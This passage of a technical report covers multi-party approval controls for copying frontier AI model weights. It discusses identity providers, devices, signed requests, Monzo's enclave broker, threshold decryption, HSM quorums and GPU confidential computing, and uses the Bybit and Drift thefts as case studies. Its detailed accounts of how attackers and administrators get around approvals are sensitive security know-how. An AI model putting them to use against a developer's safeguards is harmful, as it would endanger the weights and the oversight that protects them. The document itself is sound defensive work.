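The scores don't show whether accounts share a recovery route. Two accounts with separate weak help desks would also score 1, even though the attacker would have to fool two sets of staff. A designer should therefore use the scores to find weak recovery routes and the tracing method to find shared ones.

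If a lab registers its approvers with a second identity provider under their company email addresses, an attacker who controls the main provider can open those mailboxes, request password resets from the second provider and click the links. The separation also fails if one engineer administers both providers.

A lab can test whether an approver's two logins are independent by locking a volunteer out of both systems and recording, for each one, every person, mailbox, phone number and device involved in getting back in. Anything that appears in both records is a shared dependency, which makes the second login less independent of the first.

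### What the separation costs

Google's experience suggests that maintaining extra equipment is harder to fund than buying it. The classic defense against a compromised workstation is to give each person two computers, one for email and browsing and another only for sensitive systems. Barrett and colleagues found this "both expensive and difficult to sustain over time", even for a limited set of users. People wanted much the same features on both machines, so the company had to maintain two sets of infrastructure. Once managers' attention moved elsewhere, staff had less reason to maintain both. Phones were cheaper because most of the infrastructure already existed.

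A second identity provider could decay in the same way, because people would use it only occasionally. AWS charges nothing extra for approval teams on its backup vaults, so the main costs are the second provider, someone to run it, and rehearsals. AWS tells customers to rehearse the whole procedure and to check regularly that departures and job changes haven't left the team short of approvers.

The main drawback of directly registered keys is the risk of a permanent lockout. Google Cloud cannot help a customer who has lost too many control keys to form a quorum. The administrators must also approve a refresh at least every 730 days. If they miss the deadline, the service disables itself and every key inside it becomes unavailable. A developer that keeps the key to its weights there could then be unable to load its own model. Google Cloud therefore recommends registering at least one spare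 control key and keeping it somewhere secure.

For most labs, keys registered with the approval service and a few locked-down phones or tablets probably give the most protection for the money. A second identity provider is worth adding if the lab can find someone outside its directory team to run it. Paired workstations make sense only for the few people who administer the approval service, since a compromise of one of their workstations endangers every approval.

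### A three-approval design for a lab

Suppose a lab requires three approvals, besides the request itself, before anyone can make a full copy of its weights, such as the copy to a second cluster in the opening example. Each approval must come from a different group, and nobody belongs to more than one group.

| Group | Login | Device | Who can reset the login | What happens after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
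| Engineering, 1 of 3 | Company single sign-on | Managed laptop | Directory team and help desk | Help desk resets it |
| Security, 1 of 3 | Hardware key registered with the approval service | Phone managed by the security team | Nobody alone; all three groups must agree | Registered spare key from a safe |
| Legal and audit, 1 of 3 | Second identity provider, from another vendor | Tablet managed by an outside contractor | The contractor | Contractor checks identity in person |

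The phones and tablets are used only for approvals, and the laptops' fleet management tool doesn't manage them. The second identity provider doesn't send anything to company email. If each person is reachable 80 percent of the time, as assumed earlier, at least one person in every group is reachable 98 percent of the time. With two people per group, this would fall to 88 percent.

An attacker who controls the main identity provider can log in as an engineer, submit a request and approve it as somebody in the engineering group. The request then has one approval but still lacks two, because the attacker cannot sign with a security officer's key or reset an account in the second provider.

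The attacker may try to get the real security and legal approvers to approve the request themselves. They would see a request under a real colleague's name, already approved by an engineer, and might see no reason to refuse. AWS advises approvers to check requests through a separate channel before agreeing. In this lab, one of the two should speak to the requester, either in person or by calling a number from a list kept outside the directory. The Retool call is a reason to prefer meeting in person.

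If the provider merely stops working, the engineering group cannot log in, so no copies can go ahead until the provider is working again. Servers can keep loading the model under their standing approvals, as long as the checks on those approvals don't use the same provider.

**Loss of the managed laptops.** An attacker who captures the fleet tool can approve from an engineer's laptop, and can probably use the directory team's laptops to capture the main identity provider too. Even with both, the attacker gets only the engineering group's single approval. The design puts single sign-on and managed laptops in the same group because they are likely to fail together. If the lab had also given managed laptops to the security group, the attacker might have obtained two approvals.

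If an attacker wiped the laptops, as happened at Stryker, the engineers could not approve anything. The other two groups would still have their devices, and the lab could resume copying once it gave one engineering approver a clean machine.

**One dishonest employee.** A dishonest requester needs three approvals and has none. A dishonest approver can supply one. So can a member of the directory team, by resetting an engineer's login, or an employee who steals a spare key from the safe and is able to use it. The contractor isn't an employee but is in the same position, since they control only the legal and audit accounts.

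The exception is an administrator of the approval service, who could single-handedly supply all three approvals by changing the list of registered keys or making the service report approvals that never happened. The lab should keep the service's administrators off both single sign-on and managed laptops, and require two of them for every change. Even then, the service remains the most valuable target in the design unless the storage system can check the approvals itself.

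A smaller lab could drop the second identity provider and give the legal and audit group directly registered keys too, while keeping that group on its own tablets. The lab would not need a contractor to manage logins, but someone would still have to maintain the tablets outside the fleet tool. The design would still pass the tests above, but two of the three approvals would depend on the same list of keys and possibly on the same model of security key. Buying the two groups' keys from different manufacturers would reduce the risk of relying on one model at little cost.

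## Showing approvers exactly what they are approving

The three-approval lab design gives each group its own login and device, but all three groups may read the request on the approval service's web page. Suppose an attacker alters that page to show a request to copy the weights to cluster B, while the service passes on a request to copy them to the attacker's server. The engineer, the security officer and the auditor each read the altered page and approve. The attacker then has three genuine approvals without stealing a key or resetting a login. On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in much the same way.

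### How Bybit's wallet worked

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a multi-signature wallet. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) explains that the wallet was a smart contract, a program that runs on the network itself, and that it released money only when three of six people signed. Whoever proposes a transaction in such a wallet also signs it, so the requester can count as one of the three.

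Signers usually keep their private keys on hardware wallets, small devices that sign transactions without releasing the key. Bybit's signers all prepared and reviewed transactions on one website, Safe{Wallet}, run by the company Safe.

The contract had two parts. One held the money and the address of the other, which contained the instructions for what the wallet could do. Anyone who could change that address could replace the instructions.

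### How three valid signatures gave the wallet away

According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the attackers first broke into a Safe developer's laptop on February 4, then got past multifactor authentication by hijacking the developer's open sessions on Amazon's cloud. From February 19, Safe's website carried their altered code.

The site kept working normally for everyone else. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the code did when a Bybit signer came to approve a transaction:

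1. It saved a copy of the transaction the signer meant to sign.
2. It replaced the destination, the instructions and the type of operation with the attackers' own.
3. It sent the altered transaction to the signer's wallet for signing.
4. It put the original details back next to the new signature, so that the next signer would also see a routine transfer.

That night Bybit's chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives signed what looked like an ordinary transfer between the company's accounts. Half an hour later, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), the chief financial officer phoned Zhou to say that all the ether was gone.

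The most important change was to the operation type, from 0 to 1. Type 0 is a normal call, in which another contract runs its code on its own data. Type 1, called a delegatecall, runs the other contract's code as if it were part of the wallet, so it can rewrite the wallet's data. The attackers' contract had a function named "transfer", like the one that moves ordinary tokens, but it overwrote the stored address of the wallet's instructions.

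The three signatures were valid, so the wallet accepted them. From then on it ran the attackers' code, and the attackers no longer needed anyone at Bybit to sign. Curvegrid found that they emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, which took less than three minutes because Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. Two weeks after the theft, Zhou said that more than three quarters of the money was still traceable. In August 2026, Bybit (2026) announced a court order freezing stolen assets.

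A larger quorum would probably not have helped, because the other three signers would have looked at the same website.

### What the hardware wallets displayed

The signers' hardware wallets should have given them a second view of the transaction, separate from the website. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an analyst at Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, says the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. That criticism may be unfair, because the device may not have been able to show them. According to Safeheron, a security vendor, Zhou checked the destination on Safe's website, but his Ledger wallet displayed only some technical parameters. Curvegrid adds that basic Ledger models cannot decode a Safe transaction.

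Rivas and colleagues tested a more capable device and found that it would have shown the transaction's fields separately, but as raw values. A signer would have had to notice an unfamiliar 40-character address and a 1, indicating a delegatecall, where there was usually a 0. The 1 alone would not have proved that the transaction was malicious, because Bybit had signed a legitimate delegatecall that January.

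*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), a paper on wallet interfaces, calls this blind signing, which means approving a signature request without understanding it. The cryptography worked as designed, but it could prove only that three people had signed those bytes.

### Bybit and Safe disagree

On the first day, Bybit suggested that the attackers had exploited Safe's platform. Safe replied that it had no evidence of this and considered it highly unlikely, according to The Block's *How the largest crypto exchange hack happened* (2025). Many outside researchers sided with Safe. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), thought the attackers had infected several signers' own devices.

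The forensic evidence favored Bybit. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) describes an interim report by the security firm Sygnia, which Bybit released five days after the theft. Sygnia traced the altered code to Safe's storage on Amazon's cloud and found copies on every computer used to sign the transaction. It found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. The attackers had put clean files back on Safe's site two minutes after the malicious transaction ran. Safe then confirmed that the attackers got in through a developer's machine, but still denied that its website's front end was compromised. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Safe's own investigators later reported.

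Even after the source of the break-in was known, people disagreed about who should have prevented the loss. An executive at Ledger, which sells a competing product to companies, argued that Safe's free tool was better suited to hobbyists than to exchanges. heise online's *Biggest theft in history* reports that Zhou told the New York Times that Bybit should have "moved away from Safe". CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* notes that Bybit already knew the software was incompatible with another of its security services. Safe responded that verifying what a transaction will do is a problem for the whole industry, not only for users.

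Both companies made serious mistakes. Safe allowed the code on its live website to be changed from one developer's laptop, and Bybit relied on that website, which it did not control, to show every signer what they were approving. An AI developer that buys its approval service from a vendor could end up relying on the vendor in the same way.

### What would have stopped the theft

Trail of Bits returned to the case in *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, cautioning that it had inferred some of Bybit's practices from outside. It recommends a second check on a separate, secure computer. A script on that computer calculates the transaction's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the transaction changes, and the signer compares it byte by byte with the hash on the hardware wallet. This would have exposed the switch. But in *Implement EIP-7730 today*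 (2025), Trail of Bits acknowledges that checking across several devices takes minutes per transaction and that few people do it.

Removing the dangerous operation would have been more reliable, because it doesn't depend on signers patiently checking what they approve. Trail of Bits suggests disabling delegatecalls, and Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler contract that can only make transfers. With either change, the attackers could still have redirected the one transfer that the signers were approving, but they could not have taken over the wallet.

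A compulsory delay before large transfers would have given Bybit time to notice the attack. Rivas and colleagues also propose an internal service that compares each transaction with a fixed policy. This check must be impossible to skip, because the attackers submitted the signed transaction to the network themselves, and the contract, which required only signatures, accepted it.

Bybit's computers correctly displayed a page that was already false when it arrived, so giving each signer a cleaner laptop would not have been enough. In an earlier theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital, the attackers infected the developers' laptops. According to the research firm Four Pillars, the transaction looked normal when the developers checked it on Safe's site and in a simulation, but their hardware wallets received a request to hand over ownership.

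### The device that signs has to show the meaning

*Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) explains why the signing device needs its own screen. If one computer both displays and signs the transaction, an attacker who tampers with it can make it display legitimate data while signing malicious data. The paper proposes a separate device that only holds the key, shows the details and signs.

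Bybit's experience shows that the screen must also display something a person can understand. In an example from Trail of Bits, raw fields, including the number 500000000000000000, become "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC", along with a time limit. In May 2026 a group of wallet makers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched an open standard for such translations. Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, gives the goal as "What You See Is What You Sign". Under the standard, a separate file describes each kind of transaction in plain words, and outside reviewers can vouch for the file.

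Four Pillars argues that the standard would have stopped the Bybit theft only if the signers had read the description on the hardware wallet's own screen. It counted only 44 projects with registered descriptions that month. An AI developer has an easier task because it needs to describe perhaps half a dozen actions on its own weights, rather than thousands of contracts written by other people.

A typical hardware security key has no screen. The approval service can still tie the key's signature to one request by using the request's hash as the challenge that the key signs. But the approver depends on a computer to show which request the hash represents.

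The locked-down phones that some approvers carry can fill this gap if the phone generates the text on its screen from the same bytes it sends for signing. Opening the approval service's web page on the phone would recreate Bybit's arrangement, so the phone needs its own app. The approvers who use that app would then all depend on whoever can publish its updates. For approving access to full copies of the weights, a developer might prefer dedicated signing devices. On Ledger's devices, for example, a secure chip drives the screen directly, so there is much less software to attack than on a phone.

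### What a request for weights should contain

European payment rules already apply part of this idea. The code that confirms a customer's payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and it becomes void if either changes. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which independent signers each decode the exact bytes of a withdrawal and approve its effects, and each approval works only once.

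A request to use model weights can follow the same pattern. The values below are invented.

| Field | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Checkpoint 412 | Approvers would not know which model they were releasing |
| File hash | Fingerprint of the weight files | Someone could store a more capable model under the same name |
| Action | Copy, once | An approval to run the model could be reused to copy it |
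| Destination | Cluster B, with the fingerprint of its public key | An attacker could redirect the copy |
| Size | At most 1.2 terabytes | Other files could travel with the weights |
| Requester | The engineer's account | The requester could also act as an approver |
| Reason | Safety testing by another team | Approvers would have nothing to check with the requester |
| Expiry | 18:00 UTC today | An attacker could save an approval for later |
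| One-time number | A long random number | One approval could produce many copies |

Large models usually occupy many files. The hash can therefore cover a list that gives the name, size and individual hash of every file.

The lack of an expiry on approvals contributed to the theft of about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, on April 1, 2026. BlockSec (2026) found that the attacker had induced two of five signers to approve misleading requests in advance. Approvals on that network normally lapse quickly, but the attacker used a feature that kept these valid indefinitely. According to The Hacker News (2026), preparations had begun by March 23, and the final takeover took only minutes. A deadline of an hour or two would have given the attacker much less time to use the approvals after deceiving the signers.

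Computers sign bytes, so every system involved must turn a given request into the same bytes. Ordinary sentences won't do. As Sigma Prime points out, "Alice sends 1 ETH to Bob" leaves open which Bob is meant. A canonical encoding is a fixed rule that always gives the same bytes for the same request. If r is the encoded request, each approver i produces:

r = encode(all nine fields)

signatureᵢ = Sign(approver i's private key, r)

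Each approver has to sign the full request, r. If they signed only a label, such as "request 7731", an attacker who controlled the approval service could collect the signatures and then change the contents of request 7731.

Before it releases any data, the enforcement point makes four checks:

1. Each signature is valid for r, using a public key that the enforcement point already holds.
2. The keys belong to different people, who satisfy the quorum and do not include the requester.
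3. The request has not expired, and nobody has used its one-time number before. The enforcement point then marks the number as used.
4. The files, action, destination and size in the request match the operation that is about to run.

The enforcement point cannot check the reason, which is there for the approvers.

### A destination changed after approval

Suppose the engineer asks to copy checkpoint 412 to cluster B. Three approvers see "Copy checkpoint 412 once to cluster B, before 18:00" on their phones, and all three sign. An attacker who controls the approval service wants the copy to go to server X instead.

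The attacker first edits the destination in the request and forwards it with the three real signatures. The enforcement point encodes the edited request and gets different bytes, r′. The signatures were made for r, so for every approver:

Verify(public keyᵢ, r′, signatureᵢ) = invalid

The copy does not start, so the attacker next leaves the signed request unchanged and alters only the copy command, so that it sends the files to server X. This time the signatures are valid, and a system that checked only the signatures would release the weights. The fourth check prevents this because the request contains the fingerprint of cluster B's key, and server X has a different key.

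The attacker's remaining option is to change the destination to server X before the approvers sign, as happened at Bybit. If they approve, their signatures will be valid for server X and all four checks will pass. At Bybit, too, the contract correctly confirmed that the signatures matched the transaction. Only the approvers can catch the substitution, by reading their phones, which will display server X, before they approve.

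### A familiar name for the wrong machine

Even a careful reader can be deceived if the name on the screen is wrong. People recognize "cluster B" but not the fingerprint of its key, so the phone has to look up the name for each key. If it uses the company directory, a directory administrator can attach the name "cluster B" to server X's key. The approvers then see the name they expect, and the enforcement point finds that the destination matches the signed fingerprint. According to Catenaa, the specification for Ethereum's readable descriptions warns of a similar attack, "registry poisoning", in which a well-formed but misleading description fools the user.

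A developer can reduce this risk by storing a short list of permitted destinations in the phone app and requiring the full quorum to change it. The app could also mark any destination added in the past month as new. This approach is manageable for a company's own clusters but harder for a partner's site. The partner may replace machines often, and approvers cannot tell from a key who else can log in to the machine that holds it.

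Some actions are also too complex to describe in one sentence. An approver can judge "copy once to cluster B" on a phone, but not 600 changed lines in the program that loads the weights. If the approval service summarized those changes, approvers would again be relying on a shared display. Reviewers will probably have to read the code on a computer they trust, then confirm on the signing device that the hash matches the code they read. The request format should not include a general action such as "run this script", which would be equivalent to the delegatecall in Bybit's wallet.

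A correct description can still differ from what happens. The Ethereum Foundation made this point in October 2026, when it discussed ways to enforce a transaction's final outcome. One of them, the draft *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025), would let a user attach limits to a transaction and have the network undo its effects if the result broke them. A developer cannot undo the copying of its weights, so the enforcement point has to apply the limits during the copy, for instance by cutting the connection when it has sent the approved number of bytes.

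## Making approvals binding on the system that holds the weights

The program that checks signatures before releasing the weights runs on a computer that somebody administers. If the administrator can turn off the check or read the files without running it, requiring approvals protects the weights from everyone except the administrator. Designers should therefore ask who could get the weights without any approvals.

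How binding the approvals are depends on how they connect to the weights. Ordinary access-control software can check that the approvals exist before granting access. A broker can hold the powerful credentials and issue short-lived ones after approval. Or the developer can divide the decryption key so that several people must take part to decrypt the weights.

### Software that looks up a record

In the opening example, the approval service reports that a request has enough approvals, and the storage system releases the file. In practice the report may be one line in a database, marking request 7731 as approved. Anyone who can edit that line can approve the request. If the storage system checks the approvers' signatures on the full request instead, an administrator can no longer invent an approval, but still has other options:

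- change the rule, so that this kind of copy no longer needs approval
- replace the checking program with one that always answers yes
- read the files straight from the disk or from a backup

RAND recommends a partial remedy for the second problem. At Level 3, the developer keeps a read-only "gold image" of all software that affects the security of the weights, and frequently compares the running software with it. At Level 4, the monitoring logs go over a one-way link to a separate network, so nobody can edit them afterward. Both measures make a theft easier to discover, but the weights may be stolen before the next comparison.

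Encrypting the files helps with the third option only if the storage administrators cannot get the key. Often they can, because the storage software fetches it automatically whenever an authorized program requests a file.

This design is cheap and easy to repair, and it can enforce detailed terms such as a destination or a maximum number of bytes. It is good enough for commands that could leak only a tiny part of the weights, but not for full copies, because whoever runs the storage still decides whether to allow them.

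### Monzo's broker

Monzo, a British online bank, built a broker to control administrator access to the infrastructure that runs its more than 2,500 services. Its engineers sometimes need to make urgent changes that no automated process covers. They get access in three steps:

1. Alice, an engineer, runs a "request" command for the credentials she needs.
2. Bob, another engineer, runs "review" and approves the request.
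3. Alice runs "fetch", receives credentials that soon expire, and uses them.

Each request needs only one approval, so it involves two people, the requester and the approver. Requests appear in the company's Slack, where colleagues can see who is using powerful credentials and why.

To issue temporary credentials, the broker needs permanent ones, which Monzo calls seed credentials. For some systems, the seed is a private key that signs login tokens. Anyone who stole it could sign their own tokens without involving Bob, much like someone who stole an identity provider's signing key.

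Monzo's engineers normally deploy software on the shared platform that the broker protects, but running the broker there would have created a circular dependency. Suppose Bob approves Alice's legitimate request for one hour of administrator access. During that hour, she could read the broker's memory through the machine it runs on, or install an altered version that sends her the seed credentials. Either would give her permanent access without further approval. Monzo avoided this by running the broker and storing its secrets where the platform's administrators cannot reach them.

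**The isolated machine.** The broker runs in a Nitro enclave, a virtual machine on Amazon's cloud with no permanent storage and no direct network connection. It can communicate only with one "parent" machine, through a virtual socket. The parent relays encrypted traffic but cannot decrypt it or read the enclave's memory. According to Monzo, even administrators of the Amazon account that hosts the enclave cannot read that memory.

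**Key release to a known program.** Isolation alone would not stop an attacker from starting a malicious program in an enclave and having it collect the secrets. Amazon's system therefore calculates a hash of the software inside an enclave when it starts. The enclave can obtain a signed statement of that hash, called an attestation document. Monzo stores the seed credentials encrypted, and the broker sends them to Amazon's key management service with the document. The service decrypts them only if the hash matches the expected one, so an altered broker cannot obtain them. The service also encrypts its reply so that only that enclave can read it.

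Monzo could have kept the seed credentials in its ordinary secrets store, but the platform's administrators might then have been able to bypass the approvals, so the circular dependency would have returned.

Somebody still has to decide which hash to trust. Compiling the same source code twice often gives slightly different files, because the result can depend on the date, the folder names or the versions of the tools. Nobody could then tell from the hash which source code the program came from. Monzo had to rewrite some of Amazon's tools to make its build reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Two security engineers start from a version of the code that both trust, and each compiles it independently. If one of them has slipped in a back door, the hashes differ. Once the hashes match, the engineers use the approval system itself to deploy the new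 version.

Matching hashes rule out tampering by one engineer or one computer, but both engineers could still have missed a flaw when reading the code. The hashes could also match if an attacker took over a management tool that controls both laptops and used it to insert the same back door on each.

### Who could still get around a broker

Monzo has used the system every day for more than a year, so it is better tested than most designs of this kind. An AI developer copying it to protect model weights would need to settle several points that Monzo's description leaves open.

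Monzo does not explain how the broker distinguishes Alice from Bob. If it relies on the company's identity provider, whoever controls the provider can act as both of them, even if the enclave has no flaws. A broker for weights should instead check signatures against its own list of approvers' public keys. The developer could put that list inside the program, so that adding a false approver would change the program's hash.

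Monzo also doesn't explain who can edit the key management service's rule about which hash to accept. A single administrator with that power could add the hash of a malicious program. For model weights, editing the rule should require as many approvals as copying the weights in full.

The enforcement point is supposed to keep a record of the one-time numbers it has accepted, but an enclave has no permanent storage and loses that record when it restarts. An administrator who can restart the enclave might then resubmit an old approved request that has not expired. The enclave could prevent this by generating each one-time number itself and keeping the list of issued numbers only in memory. After a restart, it would reject all the old numbers, and engineers would have to repeat any pending requests.

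The developer must also close every other way into the storage, because administrators who keep permanent access to it can bypass the broker. The developer must still trust Amazon, because it builds the enclaves, signs the statements about them and runs the service that releases the secrets.

Monzo's engineers can use their credentials freely until the credentials expire, which suits unpredictable repairs. For a planned copy of a checkpoint, the broker should make the copy itself, so that no person holds a credential for reading the weights.

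### Dividing a key between several people

A broker is still a single program that can access the weights on its own. The alternative is to split the decryption key so that no person or program has all of it, which Thiergart and colleagues allow for and call "split knowledge".

The standard method is Shamir secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It rests on a fact from school geometry, that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the secret key is the number 42, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme, called the dealer, picks a random slope, here 17, and draws the line:

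f(x) = 42 + 17x (modulo 97)

"Modulo 97" means that numbers start again from 0 after 96, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Each person receives one point on the line as their share:

f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76, f(3) = 93

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, which nobody receives. None of these shares is large enough to wrap around, but a fourth share would be 110, which wraps around to 13.

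Now suppose the first and third people meet. They can work out the slope, and then follow the line back to zero:

slope = (93 − 59) / (3 − 1) = 17

secret = 59 − 17 = 42

The first person has only the share 59. A secret of 10 with a slope of 49 would have produced the same share, and so would a secret of 90 with a slope of 66. Every possible secret from 0 to 96 fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so 59 leaves all 97 secrets equally likely. A faster computer doesn't help, because the share contains no information about the secret.

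A real key is far larger, so the dealer has to replace the modulus 97 with a prime of more than 256 bits. For a quorum of three, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line, since it takes three points to fix a parabola. In general, a quorum of m needs a curve with m − 1 random coefficients.

Plain Shamir sharing treats all shareholders alike, so a 3-of-5 scheme is as weak as any other 3-of-5 rule when three of the people depend on the same system. To require approval from two separate groups, the dealer can split the key into two parts that are both necessary, then divide each part among the members of a different group. The shares also need to stay out of reach of the identity provider. If five approvers keep their shares in online password managers that open with the company login, whoever controls that login can collect all five.

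### Why the key should not be rebuilt

When the first and third people combined their shares, a computer calculated the whole key, 42. Anyone who controlled that computer could copy the key and from then on decrypt every file it protected without further approval, even though the approvers had agreed to only one use. The dealer's computer has the same weakness, because it holds the whole key before dividing it.

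A dishonest shareholder can exploit the meeting too. Suppose the third person hands in 95 instead of 93, and the computer displays the result:

slope = (95 − 59) / 2 = 18

secret = 59 − 18 = 41

41 doesn't open anything, so the others assume something went wrong. But the third person knows that adding 2 to their share lowered the result by 1, so they can work out that the real secret is 42. Checking each share against a public fingerprint before combining them prevents this trick, but it doesn't protect against a compromised computer.

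Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding the key. Each shareholder's device uses its share of the key to compute a partial result from the encrypted message. Combining enough partial results decrypts that one message without revealing the key or any share.

The same numbers can illustrate one common version. Let c be a number that accompanies the encrypted message, and suppose that reading the message requires c⁴². The system is one in which exponents wrap around at 97, as the shares did. The first person's device calculates c⁵⁹ and the third person's calculates c⁹³. Anyone can then combine the two:

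(c⁵⁹)⁵⁰ × (c⁹³)⁴⁸ = c⁷⁴¹⁴ = c⁴²

The last step works because 7,414 is 76 × 97 + 42. The multipliers 50 and 48 are public and depend only on which two people took part. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work backward from c⁵⁹ to 59, so the shares stay secret and the key never exists in one place. The devices can also create the shares jointly, so no dealer is needed.

When decrypting the weights requires a calculation on the approvers' devices, approving and decrypting are the same act. An administrator can't bypass approval by switching off a check, because the weights can't be decrypted without those devices. The devices still need to show approvers what they are decrypting, and if they share a supplier, one faulty update could affect them all.

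In practice, the developer encrypts the terabytes of weights with an ordinary key, called a file key here, and uses the divided key to protect only the file key. The computer that decrypts the weights must still receive the whole file key. Using a different file key for each checkpoint limits the loss if that computer is compromised.

### Hardware that counts the approvals

A hardware security module instead keeps the key whole inside a tamper-resistant machine, which is designed never to reveal the key and to use it only when enough people have authenticated. An attacker has to defeat the machine or find an operation that doesn't need the quorum. Products differ greatly in which operations those are.

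In AWS CloudHSM, the customer sets a quorum for each key when creating or importing it. The quorum can cover signing, sharing the key with another user, changing its attributes, and wrapping or unwrapping. Wrapping means encrypting one key with another so that it can be moved safely. AWS does not list plain decryption among the operations a quorum can cover. A file key is only 32 bytes long, so a developer could encrypt it as ordinary data, and one authorized user might then be able to decrypt it, however many approvals wrapping and unwrapping require. The developer should handle the file key only by wrapping, and should not allow the key that protects it to be used for ordinary decryption.

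The same product can require a quorum of administrators to create users, change passwords or alter the quorum settings. Without that protection, one administrator might be able to create enough users to fill the quorum alone.

Google Cloud's quorum, by contrast, doesn't cover everyday use of the keys. Securosys' *Authorization Policy* describes a more flexible arrangement, in which a key can carry its own policy setting the conditions for uses such as decryption and unwrapping.

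An older model from Thales requires a quorum once, at the start, instead of at each use. A set number of people bring physical tokens to activate a partition, a section of the module with its own keys. Registered client programs can then use the partition until the people holding the tokens close it. This is convenient for a service that runs all day. But an attacker who takes over a registered program can use the keys for as long as the partition stays open, so when the quorum opens the partition, it is also approving the programs that can use it.

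### What encryption cannot cover

All of these designs protect stored weights, but the weights have to be decrypted for the model to run. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that code and data must be in plaintext in the memory of the GPU, the chip that does most of a model's calculations, while it works. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the chip reads the weights constantly, and decrypting them on every read would slow it too much. Someone who can read that memory can get the weights without a decryption key or an approval.

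Serving customers prolongs this exposure, because a popular model is in the memory of many servers at all times. People cannot approve every restart, so the servers need a standing approval that lets them get the file key on their own. Anyone who can imitate a server can also get the key.

An unencrypted second copy of the weights defeats every design, including those that divide the decryption key among several people. RAND points out that thieves can take a less secure copy even when the rest of the system is sound. A training run can easily write a checkpoint to disk before anything encrypts it, or a researcher can convert the weights to another format and forget about the new file.

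Under RAND's Level 2, developers should either block copies that break the storage rules or regularly search the network for them. Under Level 3, they should also keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed places. A developer should do this before buying any special hardware. Encrypting each checkpoint inside the training program is also safer, because no plaintext file reaches the disk.

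### What current AI accelerators support

Confidential computing extends the idea behind Monzo's enclave to the machines that run models. The hardware prevents the machine's administrators from accessing a program's memory and produces a signed statement of what software is running. A key service can use this statement to release the file key only to an approved serving program. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips as supporting confidential computing.

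According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's version needs a confidential virtual machine on an ordinary Intel or AMD processor to hold the code and data before they go to the GPU. The system encrypts traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, and a firewall inside the GPU blocks the host computer from accessing the GPU's memory. The host's administrators can still shut everything down. If an attacker breaks into the confidential virtual machine, the GPU's protection also fails, so anyone who grants a standing approval needs to review everything in that machine, not only the model-serving code.

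Lost speed is now a weak objection to using confidential computing when serving models, though it was once a common one. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one eight-GPU machine with the protection on and off. When serving models, a well-configured system lost about 1 to 3 percent of its output, while untuned standard software lost 30 to 40 percent. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured losses of 13 to 27 percent on a newer Blackwell GPU, and recovered most of the loss in some tests by changing how the software schedules its work.

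Both papers found that calculations run at almost full speed. Yin and Wang attribute most of the slowdown to the connection between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found a second slowdown from encrypted traffic between GPUs, which can be larger than the first when a model is spread over several of them. Restarts can slow down more. In Yin and Wang's tests, a standard program took 287 seconds to load one large open model under confidential computing, while a purpose-built program took 8.4 seconds.

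The protected mode is a greater burden for training and research. Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight GPUs ran 10 to 13 percent slower because the chips exchange so much encrypted data. They did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently, and frontier training runs use very many machines. The protected mode also disables some tools engineers use to see where a program spends its time, because those tools could leak the contents of memory.

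The protection has gaps that matter to an approval rule:

- Physical attacks are mostly out of scope. RAND wants confidential computing at Level 4 to withstand them, but noted in 2024 that the GPU versions did not. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the keys behind its signed statements, as SecurityWeek reported. Intel (2025) replied that such attacks remain outside what its technology is meant to stop.
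- Part of a multi-GPU machine is unverified. Yin and Wang ran protected jobs across several Blackwell GPUs, but the signed statements did not cover the software that manages the switch between the chips, or the switch's routing settings.
- The GPU depends on another company's processor. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that isolate their own memory and check their own code. They point to Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that removes the processor from the set of parts that must be trusted.

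An attacker with physical access might pass off an unprotected server as a protected one and receive the file key. The list of people who could bypass the approvals therefore includes anyone who can open a server, as well as the administrators. The design still includes guards and locked racks.

NVIDIA says its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production and that confidential computing now covers the whole rack of 72 GPUs. That should make it practical to serve a very large model inside one protected area. The system still falls short of what RAND recommended for Level 5, a device like a hardware security module but built for machine learning. That device would hold the weights and allow only a narrow set of operations on them, whereas a confidential GPU runs whatever its virtual machine sends it.

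### Rare exports and daily operation

The choice between the designs depends mostly on how often the action happens and how much of the model it exposes.

| Design | Who could get the weights without the approvals | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Software that looks up a record | Administrators of the record, the rule or the storage | Frequent commands with a small, capped output |
| Broker in an enclave | Whoever can change the accepted hash; storage administrators with their own access; the cloud provider | Daily operation |
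| Threshold decryption | Whoever supplies software to enough of the approvers' devices; anyone who kept a copy of the key from before the split | Rare exports |
| Hardware module with a quorum | Users of any operation that the quorum doesn't cover; the module's maker | Rare exports, or activating a service |

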